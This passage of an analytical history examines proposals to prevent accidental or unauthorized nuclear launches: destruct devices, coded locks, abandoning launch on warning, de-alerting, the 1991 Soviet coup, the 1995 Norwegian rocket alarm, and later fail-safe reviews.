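One objection to the destruct system is that leaders might launch missiles more readily if they thought they could undo the launch. Frankel considered whether a president would "play chicken" with missiles in flight, and replied that 40 years of nuclear history hardly suggested it. That history is weak evidence, because no leader had been able to recall a missile. A president who knows that a launch is final has a strong reason to wait, and the destruct system would weaken that reason.

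If the United States fired hundreds of missiles on a false alarm, Soviet officers would see a real attack coming and have only a few minutes to respond. They might launch before the Americans had used their extra 20 minutes, and destroying the American missiles would not stop the Soviet ones. A single stray missile puts much less pressure on the country it threatens, and no president has to reverse an earlier decision. Frankel's system therefore makes much more sense for a stray missile than for recalling a mass launch.

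A destruct device would also have been less offensive to the Navy than a lock. Frankel found retired submarine commanders "implacably opposed" to locks and very uncomfortable with destruct devices, which they feared would make the missiles less reliable. If forced to choose, they leaned toward the destruct device because it would leave a captain free to fire. Frankel conceded that locks would be much cheaper.

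### Changing the orders or slowing the missiles

A government can reduce the danger of a mistaken launch without adding either device. It can stop planning to launch on warning, which changes the orders but leaves the missiles ready to fire, or it can de-alert its missiles, which makes them physically slower to launch whatever the orders.

In *No Launch on Warning*, the physician Alan Phillips described how the change of orders might work after the Cold War. When a warning looked serious, the president would decide whether to retaliate if it proved real. Crews would receive part of the launch code and wait. They would receive the rest only if sensors near cities and military bases reported a nuclear explosion, and they could fire within about a minute of the first one. If there was no explosion by the time the missiles should have arrived, the order would lapse.

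This procedure would stop almost any war caused by a false warning alone, since a faulty chip cannot produce a nuclear explosion. A weapons accident during a false alarm could still be mistaken for an attack, but that would take two very unlikely events at once. The procedure would not stop a crew from firing without an order.

Phillips considered simplicity the great advantage of the change. One country could make it alone, without a treaty or inspectors, and it would help both countries even if the other never knew. The drawback is that some land-based missiles might be destroyed before launch. Phillips replied that no attacker could count on destroying them all within a minute of the first explosion. An attacker might hope to keep the missiles from launching by setting off explosions overhead, but it would still face the submarines.

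De-alerting also protects against unauthorized and accidental launches, because it leaves missiles unable to fly. The mildest method uses a safety switch already in every Minuteman silo. Maintenance workers turn it when they enter, breaking the circuit that would ignite the first stage. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, crews took no more than two days to do this to 450 missiles in 1991. Blair estimated that, with enough crews, a force of that size could be disabled in about half a day and restored in about the same time. More drastic methods include piling earth on the silo lids, removing guidance parts or storing the warheads elsewhere. These take longer to reverse and are generally easier for another country to check. Using the switch is quick and cheap, but an outsider can't easily see its position.

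The main objection is that in a crisis both countries might race to get their missiles ready again. The country that finished first could be tempted to strike, and the other would know it. Phillips therefore thought both sides would need equal delays and intrusive inspection, which would be especially hard to arrange for submarines. The Union of Concerned Scientists replied that no race could occur if the United States also removed launch on warning from its war plans, because it would then have no reason to put the missiles back on alert.

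"Could not occur" is too strong, because a president can reverse a plan and frightened leaders might do so. But the reply does show why de-alerting should be combined with giving up plans to launch on warning. A government that still plans to launch on warning will want to put its missiles back on alert in a crisis, when doing so is most dangerous. It can leave its land-based missiles off alert if it is content to retaliate later with its submarines.

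### The Kirkpatrick committee

Defense Secretary Dick Cheney chartered a Federal Advisory Committee on Nuclear Fail-Safe and Risk Reduction, chaired by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. It reported in 1992, and much of the report is still classified. According to the *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee*, published by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, the committee had to consider whether coded locks on sea-based weapons and destruct devices on all American nuclear weapons were desirable and feasible. It also examined whether the command system could both prevent unauthorized use and carry out a genuine order in time, the two demands Carter had described in 1985.

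One of its study groups dealt only with remote destruction, first for intercontinental, submarine-launched and cruise missiles, and later also for short-range missiles and bombs. The group identified five options, which it called passive, active enable, active destruct, bi-national and open source. "Active destruct" presumably meant a signal like Frankel's, and "active enable" may have meant a weapon that would fail unless it received a further signal after launch.

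The committee's unclassified recommendations went beyond hardware to include better standards for screening personnel, agreements among several countries to consult after a nuclear incident, and crisis communications that more than two governments could use. With Russia, the committee favored sharing timely warning of launches, explaining each side's command structure to the other, and agreeing on a common vocabulary for command and control. It also proposed discussing the early deactivation of some forces.

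The Navy acted on the committee's recommendation for a device that would prevent a submarine crew from launching its missiles without a message from outside. Plans to install such devices appeared in the Pentagon's 1994 review of nuclear policy and its 1995 report to Congress, and the Navy finished the work in 1996 or 1997. The crew now has to open a safe to get a key, using a combination that arrives with the launch order. By the time the devices were installed, fewer naval weapons needed locks, because the United States had ordered tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines in 1991.

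Very little is public about what the committee recommended on destruct devices, or why. The Union of Concerned Scientists later reported that American missiles still carried no self-destruct mechanism.

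## Reception and later influence, from 1990 to 2026

The article seems to have drawn little attention. No review, news report or published letter about it from 1990 to 1992 has been found. Blair did not cite it in *Break-Up of the U.S.S.R.* (1992), a law-journal article on many of the same dangers. The reading list for a 1997 Scientific American article by Blair and colleagues included two of Blair's later works but not the 1990 article.

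Any influence the article had is hard to separate from that of Blair's later work, but his own standing is easier to see. He testified to the House Armed Services Committee in July 1991, and reporters consulted him a few weeks later, when a coup attempt in Moscow raised the question of who controlled the Soviet arsenal.

### The coup of August 1991

On August 18, 1991, officials trying to oust Mikhail Gorbachev confined him to his holiday house in Crimea and cut his communications. A team of officers there looked after his Cheget, the briefcase that let the Soviet president authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Prosecutors later published the officers' testimony, which Tsypkin (2004) translated in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*. The officers' equipment went dead at 4:32 p.m. The next morning, their commander in Moscow was told that a rock slide had damaged the cable, but he had already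 heard about the coup on the radio. By that evening, the team was flying to Moscow with the briefcase, its memory erased.

The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, also had briefcases. Yazov supported the coup, and reports conflicted about Moiseyev. Blair and colleagues wrote in 1997 that the two men held the power to launch for three days. In Tsypkin's more reassuring account, which drew partly on Blair's 1993 book, operators in Moscow switched off both briefcases. The heads of the rocket forces, navy and air force reportedly agreed to block any order from the plotters. Blair told a Senate subcommittee about that agreement in September 1991 and called it "unsettling" that so much had depended on individual commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup* (1991).

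The plotters probably could not have started a nuclear war at will. But a senior Soviet defense official said the general staff could still have retaliated without the president. If a false alarm had reached the generals that week, they would have had no president to consult.

Before the 1991 Soviet coup, specialists had worried mostly about terrorists or a mad battery commander. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky pointed out in the Los Angeles Times article *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991) that the danger now came from the top leadership. In the same article, Blair explained that the Soviet system let leaders bypass the whole chain of command and fire some missiles by remote control. Such a system protects well against a rogue crew, but it makes safety depend more on the character of the people who hold the codes.

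The breakup of the Soviet Union in December 1991 added fears of theft and of new nuclear states, because about 27,000 nuclear weapons were spread across the country. Blair wrote in 1992 that the worst predictions had not come true. Russia had brought home all the tactical weapons, the smaller ones meant for battlefields, by July 1992 with no reported loss of control. Ukraine had gained a crude veto over the missiles on its soil because it could cut communications at a headquarters that normally relayed launch orders, but Moscow could bypass that headquarters in an emergency.

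Fear of a stray Russian missile also helped the case for missile defense, which Blair opposed. Congress increased spending on it in 1991, partly to guard against accidental and unauthorized launches. Blair replied that Russian safeguards made the favorite scenario, a two-man crew firing ten large missiles, "fanciful", and that defenses would get in the way of deeper arms cuts.

Blair preferred to have countries destroy their own stray missiles, and proposed a variation on Frankel's destruct signal. A missile would blow itself up seconds after launch unless it had already received a code permitting it to fly. Many Russian missiles already carried explosive charges that destroyed them if they veered off course, so Blair thought Russia could adapt them fairly easily. With this design, no signal has to reach a missile in flight, but like a coded lock, it would not stop a launch ordered by mistake.

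### What came off alert

In response to the coup, President Bush announced at the end of September 1991 that he was taking the bombers off alert, along with 450 Minuteman II missiles and the missiles on ten Poseidon submarines. Gorbachev responded a week later by deactivating more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines and keeping his rail-mounted missiles in their garrisons. He also promised to hold his bombers at low readiness, which changed little because the Soviet Union had not routinely kept armed bombers on alert (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016). Both countries also moved thousands of tactical weapons into central storage.

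The two presidents did this without negotiating a treaty, and the main American steps took only days. Their action is the best evidence that de-alerting is practical. However, the United States already planned to scrap the missiles it took off alert, under START I, the arms-reduction treaty signed that July, and it kept its newer missiles ready. Nothing on record connects the decision with the 1990 article. The coup explains the timing, and Bush acted on the advice of General Butler, the critic of launch on warning who then headed Strategic Air Command.

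In 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries. Blair and colleagues thought this mattered little, because crews could reload the targets within seconds. A Russian missile launched by accident, without a target, would automatically revert to its wartime target.

### The Norwegian rocket

On January 25, 1995, Russian radar crews detected an unidentified rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights. The Norwegians had told Russia to expect a launch, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The rocket's path resembled that of a Trident missile from an American submarine. Even a single rocket was alarming because Russian officers thought an American attack might begin with one such missile exploding high overhead to blind their radars.

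Blair and colleagues opened their 1997 article with this incident. By their account, Yeltsin conferred with advisers while holding his nuclear briefcase, which had never before been activated in an emergency. Officers took about eight minutes to establish that the rocket was harmless, leaving a few minutes before the deadline for ordering retaliation. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, later called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age".

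Pavel Podvig, who also doubts that the 1983 alarm nearly caused a war, rated the danger of the 1995 alarm at three out of ten. In the Russia Matters interview *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), he thought it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin. He found it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. They had reason to, because the war in Chechnya had damaged Russia's military reputation and the forces that ran the warning system were resisting a takeover by the missile forces. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, believed the alert reached the briefcase but reported that it never reached the launch crews.

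Russia has never officially disclosed the details of the incident, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*. Its military maintained that the system had stopped the alarm as it should. Podvig relied partly on private conversations, but Yeltsin's public boast about using the briefcase is hardly better evidence. The analyst Joseph Cirincione wrote that Yeltsin's officers had advised a launch, though he presented this only as a belief. The incident shows that a peaceful launch, announced in advance, could cause an alarm in a calm year, but it is poor evidence that Russia nearly fired.

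This doubt further weakens the risk estimate by Barrett and colleagues, which used the rocket as its only case of a leader considering retaliation. Without that case, their estimated chance that such a leader fires would return from one in three to their starting assumption of one in two.

### The 1997 plan

By 1997 Blair worried less about Soviet strength than about Russian decay. In *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* (1997), he told Congress that Russia was relying more on nuclear weapons while its control over them weakened. Utility companies had cut off power to nuclear installations over unpaid bills, and thieves had disrupted some installations by digging up communications cables for the copper. Only a third of Russia's modern warning radars worked. The navy usually had just two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol, and most mobile missiles sat in garages, so more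 of the force depended on launching before an attack arrived.

Blair and colleagues reasoned that Russia kept its missiles on hair-trigger alert because it feared losing them to an American first strike. They therefore wanted the United States to take its weapons off alert first, beginning with the warheads best able to destroy Russian silos and command bunkers, so that Russia could then follow.

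| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Silo missiles | Store the warheads of the 50 MX missiles and pin open the safety switches on all Minuteman IIIs | Store the warheads of the SS-24s, including those on trains, and immobilize other silo missiles due for retirement |
| Truck-mounted missiles | None | Disable the launchers for at least a few hours |
| Submarines | Unload eight due for retirement, halve the warheads on the rest, and make those at sea need 24 hours to fire | Unload the 15 likeliest to be retired and make all the others need 24 hours to fire |
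| Warheads still hidden | Up to 576 on six submarines | 128 to 400 on two submarines, and 9 to 18 on trucks |

The hidden warheads were central to the plan because they would let each government wait out an alarm. They are also relevant to the objection that a crisis would start a race to put weapons back on alert.

Blair conceded in 1992 that in a serious crisis both countries would bring their forces back to readiness and prepare to fire on warning. He first proposed inspections strict enough to keep either country from gaining a "decisive head start". Inspectors would watch warhead stores continuously, and some might spend long periods inside launch control centers. Blair and colleagues later suggested electronic seals, checked by satellite, to show that nobody had put a removed part back into a missile.

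The 1997 plan also made a head start less valuable. If Russia restored its missiles first and destroyed every American silo, the United States would still have hundreds of warheads at sea, each able to destroy the center of a large city. This reasoning works less well for Russia. A Russian general might doubt that two submarines, neither able to fire for a day, would survive long enough to receive an order, and would then want the silo missiles ready as soon as possible. Blair and his colleagues also admitted that neither country could check the other's submarines at sea without elaborate arrangements. Their argument is convincing for the United States, but Russia would have needed a more secure force before it could safely risk losing a race to restore missiles.

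### One submarine, eight cities

Blair next worked with a group of physicians on *Accidental Nuclear War* (Forrow, Blair and colleagues, 1998), a report in the New England Journal of Medicine. They estimated that missiles from a single Russian submarine would kill 6,838,000 Americans in firestorms.

The submarine in Forrow and colleagues' scenario carries 16 missiles, each with four 100-kiloton warheads, and aims two missiles at each of eight urban areas. Four missiles fail, so 48 warheads arrive, eight in each of four areas and four in each of the others. Forrow and colleagues assumed that almost everyone within 4.3 kilometers of an explosion, an area of about 58 square kilometers, would die because the heat would start fires that merged into one. They used the 1990 census to count the residents inside these circles, correcting for overlaps, and estimated 3,193,000 deaths in New York alone.

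They called the estimate conservative because it leaves out daytime crowds in city centers and fallout, which they thought might kill more people than the fires. But the total depends heavily on where the missiles are aimed, which they had to guess. They chose industrial, financial and transport targets in or near large cities. Missiles aimed at remote bases would kill far fewer people.

Their scenario also fits poorly with their account of the danger. They reported that several authorities considered a false warning the most likely cause of an accidental attack, but a government that believed it was under attack would probably fire much more than one submarine's missiles. They chose a submarine partly because Russian commanders could not continuously monitor its crew or electronically override an unauthorized launch. In 1992 Blair had judged the threat of such a launch almost certainly too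 small to justify missile defenses. By 1998 he and his coauthors could cite a leaked CIA warning that some Russian submarine crews might be able to launch on their own authority.

### Alert forces and fail-safe reviews today

Neither the United States nor Russia adopted the general stand-down that Blair wanted. In *Primed and ready* (2007), Blair still argued that Cold War habits undermined both countries' efforts to control their weapons. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, American bombers remained off alert in 2016, as did the weapons of India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the United States keeps a policy of launch on warning. Russian practice is harder to establish. Podvig said in 2020 that the standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory before launching, whereas Blair and colleagues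 had described forces that regularly drilled to launch within 15 minutes.

Recent efforts have focused on fail-safe reviews, in which a government examines its own safeguards against unauthorized, mistaken or accidental use of nuclear weapons. Former senator Sam Nunn, who had pressed for the American review of 1992, proposed in 2020 that every nuclear-armed state conduct one. Congress ordered a second American review in the defense law for 2022. *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) listed possible safeguards, from limits on the president's sole authority to order a launch to a system for destroying missiles in flight, the idea Frankel had worked out in 1990.

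The review ended in 2024. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that Congress has received a briefing on it. Berghofer (2025) assumed in *Guarding the unthinkable* that no briefing had taken place, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative is more likely to be right because it worked with Congress to obtain the review. Berghofer also found that the Trump administration had made no public statement about the findings or how it would act on them.

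In February 2026, 75 senior figures called on all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards. In their appeal, the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), they also asked the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain to consider a joint statement of support. They warned that using artificial intelligence (AI) in attack warning, threat assessment and decision-making could make nuclear use more likely. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thinks AI could improve early warning, but cautions that AI systems need large amounts of accurate training data and that little exists from real nuclear conflict.

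A government can conduct a fail-safe review without a treaty, inspectors or a willing adversary, so a review is much easier to start than de-alerting. However, other countries cannot tell whether a secret review has changed anything. The campaign's organizers have held workshops with experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan, but their published list does not include Russia, the country whose controls worried Blair most in the 1990s. Berghofer suggested that France and Britain set an example by explaining their safeguards publicly. France already describes some of its safeguards in its defense code, including the separation between the people who secure the weapons and those who would carry out an order to use them.
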